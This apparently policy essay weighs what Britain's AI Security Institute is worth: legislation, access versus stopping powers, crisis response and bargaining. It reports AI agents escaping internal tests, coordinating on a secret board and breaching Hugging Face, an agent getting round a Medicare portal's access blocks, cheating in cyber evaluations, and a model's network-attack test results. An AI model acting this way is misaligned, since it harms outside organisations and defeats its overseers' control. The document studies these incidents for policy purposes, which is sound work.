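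The ability also decays if nobody maintains it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that Britain will have to "retain, resource and constantly refresh" its capabilities at the frontier. The two newest OpenAI models both always get through UK AISI's hardest network, so the institute needs a harder one to tell them apart. A country that ran an institute for two years and then let its staff leave would keep very little of the option.

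### How likely is a British law?

In January 2025, the British government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" publish a consultation on binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, to strengthen its voluntary work with developers rather than replace it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes a bill that officials were then drafting to deal with risks to public safety while supporting growth.

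By the end of that year, ministers were speaking more vaguely. In December a minister told MPs that the government's approach to AI laws would "balance growth and safety" and remain adaptable (debate republished by Parallel Parliament, 2025). In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI.

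Pressure for a law grew during 2026, partly because AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests. Several groups made proposals, and the government tabled a narrower one.

| Proposal | Access powers | Stopping powers | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute, July | Yes | Conditions on release, and intervention when harm appears | Recommendation |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September | One AI regulator with powers of enforcement | The same regulator | Recommendation |
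| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, September | Monitoring of the inputs to superintelligence | A ban on superintelligence | Private member's bill |
| "Kill-switch" amendments in the House of Lords | None | Last-resort shutdown of AI systems or data centres | Government opposed them |
| Government clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, October | Information about some AI incidents, perhaps more | None | MPs debated the bill in late November |
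| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November | Yes | Pause training, delay or forbid deployment, suspend services | Recommendation |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, said in July that the British institute had world-class technical capacity but was "disconnected from regulatory action", which left a gap between finding a risk and preventing it, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In effect, it was saying that Britain had paid for the ability to test models but not for a body that could act on the results. It wanted a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and step in when they caused harm.

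The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses of Parliament, noticed the same gap. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* says that existing laws mostly apply when somebody uses an AI system, so they put the responsibility on users rather than designers. It adds that regulators cannot test systems before release or prevent a release they think too dangerous.

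The Commons committee's report in November went furthest in proposing how to connect testing with enforcement. Developers had told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company set its own safety threshold and judged for itself whether it had met it. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, the committee recommended that ministers decide which risks society should accept, the institute supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, enforce the requirements. The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill to establish this system in the next parliamentary session. They also want the rules to apply while a company is still developing a model, because some of the year's worst incidents happened during testing.

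Ministers have kept the possibility of regulation open without committing to it. In August, Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that if regulation came to seem a useful lever, "of course, we will look at it" (ITPro, *Reports*). He went further in an October speech, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the accompanying announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far the rules should go and even which risks they should cover.

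The government's own clause is the proposal nearest to becoming law, and accounts of it differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece written days after the government tabled the clause, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill. Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in November, describes a much narrower power. He says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover,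 the minister said he might have to write to her.

Neither writer is neutral, since Smith opposes the clause and Miller heads a company that sells AI monitoring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* supports the narrower reading, since it describes the purpose as understanding how AI incidents happen and preventing repeats. But it also says that secondary legislation will follow after consultation with industry, and a good deal could depend on that legislation. On either reading, the clause is about getting information, and neither account mentions a power to stop a release.

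The government opposed amendments from members of the House of Lords that would have let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre that posed a catastrophic risk. The Cabinet Office answered that the country cannot "simply turn AI off", and that blocking access in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere, according to Mondaq (2026). The bill to ban superintelligence is unlikely to pass either, since private members' bills rarely do without the government's support.

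Burnham's plans at the end of November did not include a law giving anyone stopping powers. According to 10 Downing Street, he wants international agreement on four principles, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risk.

Given all this, a 30% chance of stopping powers in the next few years looks reasonable and perhaps a little generous. Two parliamentary committees want them, and another serious incident could persuade ministers quickly. But the government has not kept its first promise in nearly two years, and it rejected an emergency power that members of the Lords offered it. New access powers look considerably more likely.

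### Access powers or stopping powers?

If a government can give an institute only one kind of power, which kind would add more value? Suppose developers let the institute test half of their releases and heed its warnings 20% of the time. On average, a release is then worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 54.5 = 5.45 units more than it would be without an institute.

| Situation | Releases tested | Warnings heeded | Value per release | Gain from the new power |
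|---|---|---|---|---|
| No powers | 50% | 20% | 5.45 | |
| Full access | 100% | 20% | 10.9 | 5.45 |
| Full uptake | 50% | 100% | 27.25 | 21.8 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 54.5 | 49.05 |

On these numbers, a perfectly used stopping power adds four times as much as an access power. Together they add more than the sum of their separate gains, because access allows more tests and the stopping power lets the institute act on the warnings that result. In general, access adds more only if the share of warnings that developers heed is larger than the share of releases they let the institute test. If developers had allowed tests of only 10% of releases, full access would add 9.8, while heeding every warning would add 4.4.

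Britain may already be past the point at which access would matter most. Narayan told Parliament in July that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). For those three companies, the tested share might be well above half. But voluntary access varies. ITPro reported in October that the institute had "once again" received major American models before release, though Anthropic had reportedly held back its latest one.

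The table also treats tested and untested releases as equally risky, but a company has the most reason to withhold the models that worry it most. Suppose the institute sees half of the models, and these have a 6% chance of a flaw while the rest have a 14% chance. A test is then worth 26.7 units on a model from the first group and 82.3 on one from the second. Full access would add 8.2 units per release and full uptake 10.7, so the two would be much closer than in the table.

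The bigger problem with the figure for stopping powers is that a British law doesn't apply abroad. The Cabinet Office's objection to the kill switch is a good one here. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most of the best models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction. If the British regulator banned a model, its developer could still sell it in other countries, and an attacker abroad could use it against a British hospital.

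Suppose a British ban affects only a tenth of what is at stake in a release, so both the harm it prevents and the losses from delay are a tenth as large. Full use of the ban then adds 2.2 units per release instead of 21.8. Full access still adds 5.45, because the warning it gives the developer might change the developer's decision for the whole world. Access may well be the better power to get first for a country with a small share of the market, but a stopping power would be worth far more to the United States or the EU.

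The same discount applies to the ability to test, whose value would fall from 98 units to about 10 if the only body with stopping powers were British. The value could rise again if a developer repaired a model everywhere to avoid losing British customers, or if a regulator with a larger market relied on British tests. UK AISI's ability to test could therefore be worth more to the European AI Office than to any British regulator, if UK AISI and the Office find a way to share results that developers gave in confidence.

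Another advantage of access powers is that a regulator can use them to test a model even if no one has decided how much risk is too much. It can't sensibly forbid a release without such a threshold, and the first gap on the Commons committee's list is that Britain has never defined one.

### The case against new powers

People who oppose these powers usually worry about trust, speed and candour. Voluntary cooperation has given UK AISI early access to leading models, which Narayan called "really, really unique" outside the United States. As Aghion and Tirole's model predicts, a company that now volunteers a list of known weaknesses might send only what the law requires once that information could stop it from releasing a model.

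Companies might be less candid with a regulator that had full access and full stopping powers, so its tests might catch fewer flaws. If they caught 60% of flaws instead of 80%, with the same rate of false alarms, each release would still be worth 37.5 units, against 5.45 under the voluntary arrangement. The share would have to fall to about 22% before the two were equal. A loss that large would be surprising, since testers would have a legal right to see the model. But this assumes that the regulator can stop releases worldwide. Under the British ban, which reaches only a tenth of the stakes, a much smaller loss of candour would wipe out the gain.

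The Commons committee proposed separating the institute from the regulator to keep both trust and enforcement. The US has long split the two roles in aviation, between the NTSB and the FAA. The split works less well for AI, because the regulator would need the institute's findings in order to act. If the institute passes everything on, developers will be as guarded with it as with the regulator. If it doesn't, the regulator will have to build its own ability to test while six or more releases go by. A workable compromise might be to pass on only the findings that cross a published threshold, so that developers can predict what will stay private.

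Speed is a more practical worry. No British company makes leading general-purpose models, and Smith argues that this makes quick access to foreign ones essential, including for defence. Her example is a flaw that someone found in October, using OpenAI's tools, in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. If Britain gets such tools later than its attackers do, the harm goes beyond lost sales.

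Smith cites research by GovAI, a research organisation, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. She attributes this to regulation. That is probably partly right, but Britain had no law that let a regulator delay a frontier model, so something else must explain much of its figure, such as data protection rules or the companies' own priorities. The EU's figure is four points higher, so its extra AI rules had accounted for roughly four points at most by then. We can't tell from this what will happen under the AI Office's enforcement powers, which are only a few months old.

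The release example already counts delay as a loss of 150 units. Raising that to 250, to allow for defenders who have to do without the model, would lower the value of the test from 54.5 to 37.5. A regulator should ignore an alarm only if it believes a delay would cause a loss of more than about 470, nearly half the loss from the flaw itself. If defenders do depend on a model, a regulator could also let them have it first and delay the general release, much as the US Commerce Department did when it let trusted partners use Anthropic's restricted models in June.

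Smith's remaining complaint is about democratic scrutiny. The government added its clause at the last stage when the bill could easily be changed, and she expected Parliament to have about one day to examine a very broad power. This is a reason to draft such powers with more care and debate, and it seems stronger than the other objections to the clause. Powers that ministers acquire in a hurry may also cover the wrong risks. This clause is part of a cyber security bill, so it has no obvious effect on a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

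### Does having an institute put off regulation?

Critics of voluntary testing sometimes suspect that institutes make regulation less likely. A minister who faces demands for a law can point to a well-funded body of experts and say the problem is in hand. If they are right, the ability to test is worth less than 98 units, because its value depends on the probability of regulation, which the institute lowers.

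An institute that makes a law less likely could leave a country worse off, depending on how much it lowers the chance. Suppose a law would have a 30% chance of passing without an institute, and 30 releases would take place while the law mattered. If the law passed without an institute, the first six releases would go untested and testing the other 24 would be worth 54.5 units each, so the expected value is 0.3 × 24 × 54.5 = 392 units. Suppose instead that an institute lowers the chance of a law to 20%. If the law passes, all 30 releases are tested under it, and if it doesn't, voluntary testing still brings 5.45 units a release. The expected value is then 327 + 131 = 458 units, so the country is better off with the institute. If the institute lowered the chance to 10%, the total would be 311 units, and the country would be better off without it.

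| Releases while the law would matter | Lowest chance of a law (down from 30%) at which the institute still pays |
|---|---|
| 12 | 6% |
| 30 | 16% |
| 60 | 19% |
| 120 | 21% |

If AI regulation will matter for a long time, an institute that cut the chance of a law by a third would do more harm than good. Over a short period, it would do more harm than good only if it cut the chance by about four fifths or more. If the law were a British ban that affected only a tenth of what is at stake, the institute would be worth having even if it made a law impossible, because voluntary testing would already do more good than the law was likely to.

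UK AISI may have helped delay legislation. Ministers use it to defend the voluntary system. When Narayan gave evidence in July, he noted the institute's access to new models while saying that legislation might come eventually. The government has also postponed its bill while the institute grew. The EU, which legislated first and set up its AI Office to carry out the law, now has powers that Britain and the United States lack.

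None of this is strong evidence that the institute caused the delay. The government promised binding rules in January 2025, when the institute was already more than a year old, so having an institute didn't prevent the promise. Ministers have often talked about growth, which would be a reason to put off a law with or without an institute. The EU also regulates more readily than Britain or America in most industries.

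There is at least as much evidence that UK AISI has made a law more likely. Its disclosure that agents had taken unauthorised action during its tests made the debate about compulsory testing more urgent, according to eWeek. The Prime Minister read the institute's warning aloud to MPs. The Commons committee's case for a regulator depends heavily on the institute's reputation, since the regulator would take its evidence from an existing body that most people trust. In October ITPro quoted the minister telling developers not to release a system whose risks they cannot control, which is hard to say convincingly without experts who can tell when the risks are out of control. Overall, the institute could easily make a law more likely. But a government that wanted an excuse not to legislate would find one in its institute, and this may happen in some countries and not in others.

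Delaying regulation can also be sensible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with the help of more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may lock in rules that don't work, and governments that wait for firm evidence may be too late to prevent the harm. Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to legislation as well as to release. A bad law can be hard to repeal, so waiting to legislate has quasi-option value too. An institute raises that value because the government learns more while it waits.

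But waiting to regulate makes sense only if the government can still act on what it learns, and then does. Every open-weight model released in the meantime limits what it can do, since no later law can withdraw the copies. And the government will never act if no finding would ever be enough. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and they recall how tobacco and fossil-fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, so a government that demands proof before it will ask for that evidence may never get the proof.

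They conclude that governments should begin with rules designed to produce evidence. Their list of 15 includes public AI institutes, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Most of these are access powers or similar to them, and four of the Commons committee's ten gaps cover similar subjects. The evidence dilemma is much less severe for such rules, because a useless reporting duty wastes some paperwork and is fairly easy to drop. The dilemma remains for stopping powers, where a mistake in either direction could have serious consequences.

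A government that delays regulation in order to learn can show this by saying in advance which findings would lead it to act. Narayan promised to look at regulation if "the right mechanism and lever changes in time", but he named no finding that would trigger this, so nobody can tell whether the institute has already produced one. He could, for instance, promise to introduce a bill if a developer releases a model without fixing a flaw above a certain severity that the institute had reported, or if two of the leading companies refuse testing in the same year. The institute's reports would then have a known chance of changing a government decision, and a developer thinking of ignoring one would have to take that chance into account.

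## What is the knowledge worth in a crisis?

A government that has never said what would make it regulate AI may have to act within days if an AI system does serious damage. It could start without a new law. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make temporary emergency regulations, which lapse after a week unless Parliament approves them. Police can investigate, and the National Cyber Security Centre can tell organisations what to disconnect. Regulators can enforce existing security duties on essential services, and departments can stop using a product. In June, the US Commerce Department needed only an export-control letter to make Anthropic switch off two frontier models.

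In ordinary times, much of UK AISI's advice goes to developers, who would bear the burden of acting on it. In a crisis, it also goes to officials who want to act but don't know what will work, so people should follow it much more often, as Aghion and Tirole would expect when a superior is short of time. But the institute is short of time too, and anything it has to find out after the attack begins may come too late, so most of the value lies in what it already knew.

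### The time that knowledge saves

Suppose an attack by AI agents does 10 units of harm a day until the government finds a response that works. Starting from nothing, that takes 14 days and the harm comes to 140 units. If officials already know what such agents can do and what stops them, it takes 4 days and the harm is 40. The knowledge saves 100 units per crisis. With a 25% chance of such a crisis each year, it is worth:

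0.25 × 10 × (14 − 4) = 25 units a year

This assumes that officials always act on what the institute tells them. If they acted on it only 20% of the time, as the developer did in the release example, the information would be worth 5.

| Change to the example | Value per year |
|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| A 10% yearly chance of a crisis | 10 |
| The developer's engineers would find the answer by day 7 anyway | 7.5 |
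| Same 140 units over 14 days, but harm starts small and rises steadily | 32 |
| Same 140 units over 14 days, but harm starts large and falls steadily | 18 |
| The attack is over within 4 days whatever anyone does | 0 |

The last row is a real possibility because software can do damage quickly. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies it is designed to handle. A faster attack does more harm each day, so each day saved is more valuable, but the damage may be done before a quicker response could help. Some attacks last long enough for a quicker response to help, as the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions did.

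### Claude Mythos Preview

Britain had something like a rehearsal for a crisis in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public. Nobody was under attack, but officials had to decide quickly how worried to be.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that UK AISI gave the model. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker must complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

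Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may be able to try more than once, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would have an 83% chance of at least one success.

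A real network would be harder to attack. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. Mythos also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial system. A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

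The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic's announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It could work that fast because it had already built the simulated networks and tested other models on them. Without those models' scores, nobody could have judged whether 22 steps was alarming.

Two days after the results came out, Kendall and Jarvis cited them in their letter to business leaders. They added the institute's estimate that frontier cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. They told businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified under the government's basic security scheme, and sign up for free warnings from the National Cyber Security Centre. They said they would recommend the same precautions against ordinary attacks. Richard Horne, the centre's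 chief executive, published a companion post the same day, and later called Mythos a "warning shot". Clarke reports in *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* that Horne didn't yet consider AI a national security threat, because the new models were exposing more weaknesses rather than inventing new kinds of attack.

On 21 April Ofcom, which regulates communications, wrote to operators of essential services telling them to assess the risks from frontier AI and act on them, in line with their existing security duties. The letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited UK AISI's test, and in it Ofcom promised to check on progress. In about a week, a finding from a body without legal powers had become part of the instructions of a regulator that has them. But while ministers had called Mythos "substantially" more capable than earlier models, Ofcom wrote "incrementally",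 which gives operators less reason to hurry.

Banks acted before they had the institute's results. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that by 13 April the Bank of England planned to discuss Mythos with them. The US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada had held emergency sessions by then, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. On 22 April the industry group that the Bank of England convenes said that the sector was "prepared". In June the same group told firms that they might have to fix flaws within days instead of weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Both statements could be true, but if firms needed to patch that much faster, the sector was perhaps less prepared than the group had said.

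The institute's test probably didn't cause the banks to meet, and the advice that followed wasn't new. I think the test's main contribution was a sense of proportion. Before it, people had Anthropic's claims about its own product and a good deal of scepticism about them. Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford who used to run the National Cyber Security Centre, said in The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic* that the report had brought "much needed rigorous realism to the frenzy". He compared Mythos to a striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper.

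That comparison is useful for deciding whom to help first, since it points to small and badly defended organisations. But those organisations may lack the money or staff to respond. In May, *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) reported that outdated technology made up 28% of central government systems on average and between 10% and 50% of those in NHS trusts. A hospital with three technicians and a system too old to patch may be unable to act on a warning even if its staff believe it.

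Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts the sceptics' points that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests and that its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This fairly answers people who predicted disaster, but it does little to rebut UK AISI, which had claimed only that Mythos could beat weak defences.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents got out during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to attack. The agents coordinated through a secret message board and reached one of Hugging Face's production databases.

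Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and ended it within two days, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but it didn't know whose agent was responsible. OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI hadn't known that its agents were attacking anyone.

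Some of what happened would not have surprised UK AISI. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a benchmark it published in March to measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. In April it reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of a human operator. On the day OpenAI admitted what had happened, the institute published a post saying it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

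The institute therefore knew that agents could do this kind of thing, but there is no public evidence that any institute knew OpenAI's agents were doing it. The behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment in May, more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Pre-deployment testing would not have revealed it, because an institute tests the models a company hands over, not what the company's agents do in its own research. General knowledge also didn't prevent UK AISI's own test agents from taking unauthorised action against outsiders that summer.

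OpenAI could have known much sooner. It missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face at least knew that someone had attacked it. Australia's government found out about its own intrusion only because OpenAI sent an email.

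On 18 June, during an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent was looking up public spending on medicine when it reached a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. The portal repeatedly refused it access to some information, but the agent found a way round the blocks and opened non-public files. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of the agent reaching patient records. Services Australia said the agent had written files to an internal server, which investigators were still checking in September.

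| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing its models' past behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, which staff check once a day |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes six reports of misbehaving models, without this one |
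| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |

Most of these dates come from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The last is from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on emails and texts the government released in November. OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, called both the delay and the choice of a public mailbox unacceptable.

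The harm was small. Albanese's deputy, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor", and the portal held no personal records. But the delay would have been just as long if the agent had been doing something worse. In the time-saved example, an attack that causes 10 units of harm a day and goes unnoticed for 84 days has caused 840 units before anyone begins to respond. Cutting the response from 14 days to 4 would prevent only about a tenth of the total harm.

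More testing by Australia's institute would not have shortened those 84 days. In May it had agreed to share research findings with UK AISI, but neither institute could share information about an incident it hadn't heard about. Once the email arrived, the Australian institute's staff were among the last to know, though they were the officials best placed to judge what an agent like this might do next. The government then included the institute in the taskforce that is reviewing how to handle AI-related cyber incidents.

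### Britain's plans for agent incidents

Britain began preparing before the Medicare breach became public. On 7 September, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that £115 million from the defence budget would pay for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said the controls the National Cyber Security Centre already recommends, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's known incidents.

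On 12 October he also announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI would work out how to contain and respond to agent incidents. The government would look at how to identify and report near misses, in which an AI system escapes control without doing serious harm, and would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for this. It would also use frontier models to search its own systems for flaws, after two pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000. Narayan said that a central monitoring service had already cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to 8, according to Infosecurity Magazine. None of this required new knowledge about frontier models, but it might do more to limit an attack than another round of tests.

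Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who had complained that the announcement put no obligation on developers, also told ITPro that incident reporting might apply only to the victims. This is a serious objection, because Narayan had told Parliament that every organisation affected in the summer met its country's cyber security standards, and that the missing controls were those on the agents. If so, the companies running the agents held most of the useful information. Neal Swaelens, whose company, Manifold Security, would benefit from a rule on monitoring, argued that a duty to report is little use unless someone is watching what agents do while they run. The Medicare case supports him, because OpenAI didn't notice the problem until August and so couldn't have reported it in June.

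The plans have since become more concrete, but they don't fully answer either criticism. On Miller's reading, the clause the government later added to the bill leaves near-miss reports voluntary, and Burnham's 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks applies to essential services. If the 24 hours start when the victim notices the attack, a British equivalent of Services Australia would have had nothing to report for 84 days.

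### What needs an institute and what doesn't

Splitting the 14-day response into stages gives a rough idea of how much an institute contributes. The split is invented, like the other numbers, but it keeps the totals from the earlier example.

| Stage of the response | Days if unprepared | Days if prepared | What shortens it | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the attack and who or what is behind it | 5 | 1 | Monitoring by developers and victims, and a duty to report | 10 |
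| Working out what the agents can do and what would stop them | 4 | 1 | An institute's prior knowledge | 7.5 |
| Deciding who will act, and under which power | 2 | 1 | Drills and plans agreed in advance | 2.5 |
| Carrying out the response | 3 | 1 | Response teams, backups and spare systems | 5 |

The institute accounts for 7.5 of the 25 units. Its share would be smaller if people can stop an attack without understanding it, as Hugging Face did before it knew whose agents had broken in. Most of what would have helped in summer 2026 was ordinary security work, such as reading logs, answering messages in the right mailbox and running existing safeguards.

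The institute's share would be larger if the right response depended on facts about the model. Disconnecting one company's servers might end an attack by agents that run only there, but not one by agents that can copy themselves elsewhere. Blocking a model is pointless if attackers can get the same ability from an open-weight one. Officials also need to know when not to act. A minister who believed that Mythos could break into any bank might order banks offline, and the institute's finding about weak defences would be a good reason not to.

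This knowledge has to be up to date. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from getting new American models. When Narayan spoke in October, UK AISI had only just resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If a crisis had happened during the block, the institute would have had to rely on what it knew about older models.

UK AISI can also help others prepare. A hospital planning a drill needs to know how fast an attacker might move, and the institute can tell it that AI models complete the 32-step attack much faster than the 20 hours a skilled human needs. A drill that gives the defenders a whole day would be too easy. The institute also has practice in reading long records of what agents did, which is the main work in investigating an incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two independent research groups, METR and Redwood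 Research, to do this, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the behaviour had begun in May. A government investigator with a legal right to the records could have started with those from May.

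## Does the knowledge strengthen a government's hand in negotiations?

Ministers can act alone in a crisis, but Britain has to negotiate for most of what it wants from AI developers and the governments that control them. An institute's knowledge could help by leaving the government better off if talks fail, letting it check whether the other side keeps its word, or giving it something to trade.

### Nash's bargaining solution

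In 1950 the mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties would divide the gains from an agreement. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they don't agree. Nash set four conditions. No other deal may be better for both sides, parties in identical positions must get identical shares, the units of measurement must make no difference, and neither must removing options that nobody would have chosen. Only one division meets all four. It is the one that gives the largest result when the two parties' gains over their fallbacks are multiplied together. If they are dividing a fixed sum and value every unit equally, it works out as:

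Share = own fallback + (total − both fallbacks) / 2

Suppose a government and a company are dividing 100, and both get nothing without a deal. If they split the gains from a deal equally, each gets 50. If the government's fallback rises to 20, the gains fall to 80, so the government gets 20 + 40 = 60 and the company gets 40. The government gains 10 from the better fallback without using it.

In this model, knowledge doesn't change the outcome unless it changes the total or one side's fallback. A government that proves an AI system is dangerous, but has no way to act on the proof, still gets 50. Nash assumed that each side knows the other's fallback. In real talks, a government that wrongly believes the company has a fallback of 40 might settle for 30, so learning the truth would be worth 20 to it.

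Knowledge can increase the value of a deal if the other side wants it. If a government and a company split a deal worth 100 equally, each gets 50. If the government adds test results worth 20 to the company, there is 120 to divide and each side gets 60. But if the company would have got the results for free without a deal, the government still gets only 50. An institute therefore can't bargain with anything it publishes or gives away.

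Whether countries reach a deal can depend on whether they can check each other's promises. Suppose two countries consider promising to hold back dangerous models. Each gains 30 if both keep the promise, and loses 40 if it keeps the promise while the other cheats. A country that thinks the other is 50% likely to cheat expects to lose 5 by signing, so it should refuse. But if its institute has an 80% chance of catching the cheating early enough for the country to drop its own promise and lose nothing, it expects to gain 0.5 × 30 − 0.1 × 40 = 11, and should sign.

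### Bargaining with developers

Before UK AISI tests a model, it and the developer have to agree on how early it gets the model, which safeguards the developer will switch off, and what the institute may publish. Suppose the agreement is worth 100 to the two together. Without it, the institute could still test the model after release, which is worth 10 to the institute, and the developer could rely on its private testers, which is worth 30 to the developer.

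| What changes | Total | Government's fallback | Developer's fallback | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| The government learns that the model is dangerous but can't act on it | 100 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| The institute gets better at testing released models | 100 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| The institute learns to find flaws that private testers miss | 120 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
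| A law fines developers that refuse a test | 100 | 10 | 0 | 55 |

UK AISI has so far relied mostly on being useful, which raises the total the two sides share. Its findings could also weaken the developer's fallback, even if no new law is passed. Suppose turning the institute away raised the chance of a law that would leave the company 50 worse off from 30% to 50%. The company's fallback would drop by 10, and the government's share would rise by 5. A company that expects no law whatever it does would not have this reason to cooperate.

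The AI Security Institute can also check some of what developers claim, as it did in its simulations with GPT-6 Astra. In July 2026 it described early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. Outsiders can examine these systems only if the company agrees.

A prime minister can speak to the companies directly. According to the Associated Press, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, two days before his warning to MPs. On the day of the warning, Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. There is no sign that Burnham asked for the delay. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

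### What the institutes give each other

UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview in April attracted interest from other governments. Later that month the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, home to the five companies that control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

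Two partnerships soon followed. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May, and the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, work together on testing methods and perhaps exchange staff. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June about understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. Australia and Germany can offer researchers, money and political support, but neither has one of the leading developers, so neither can give Britain access to a model that an American company holds back.

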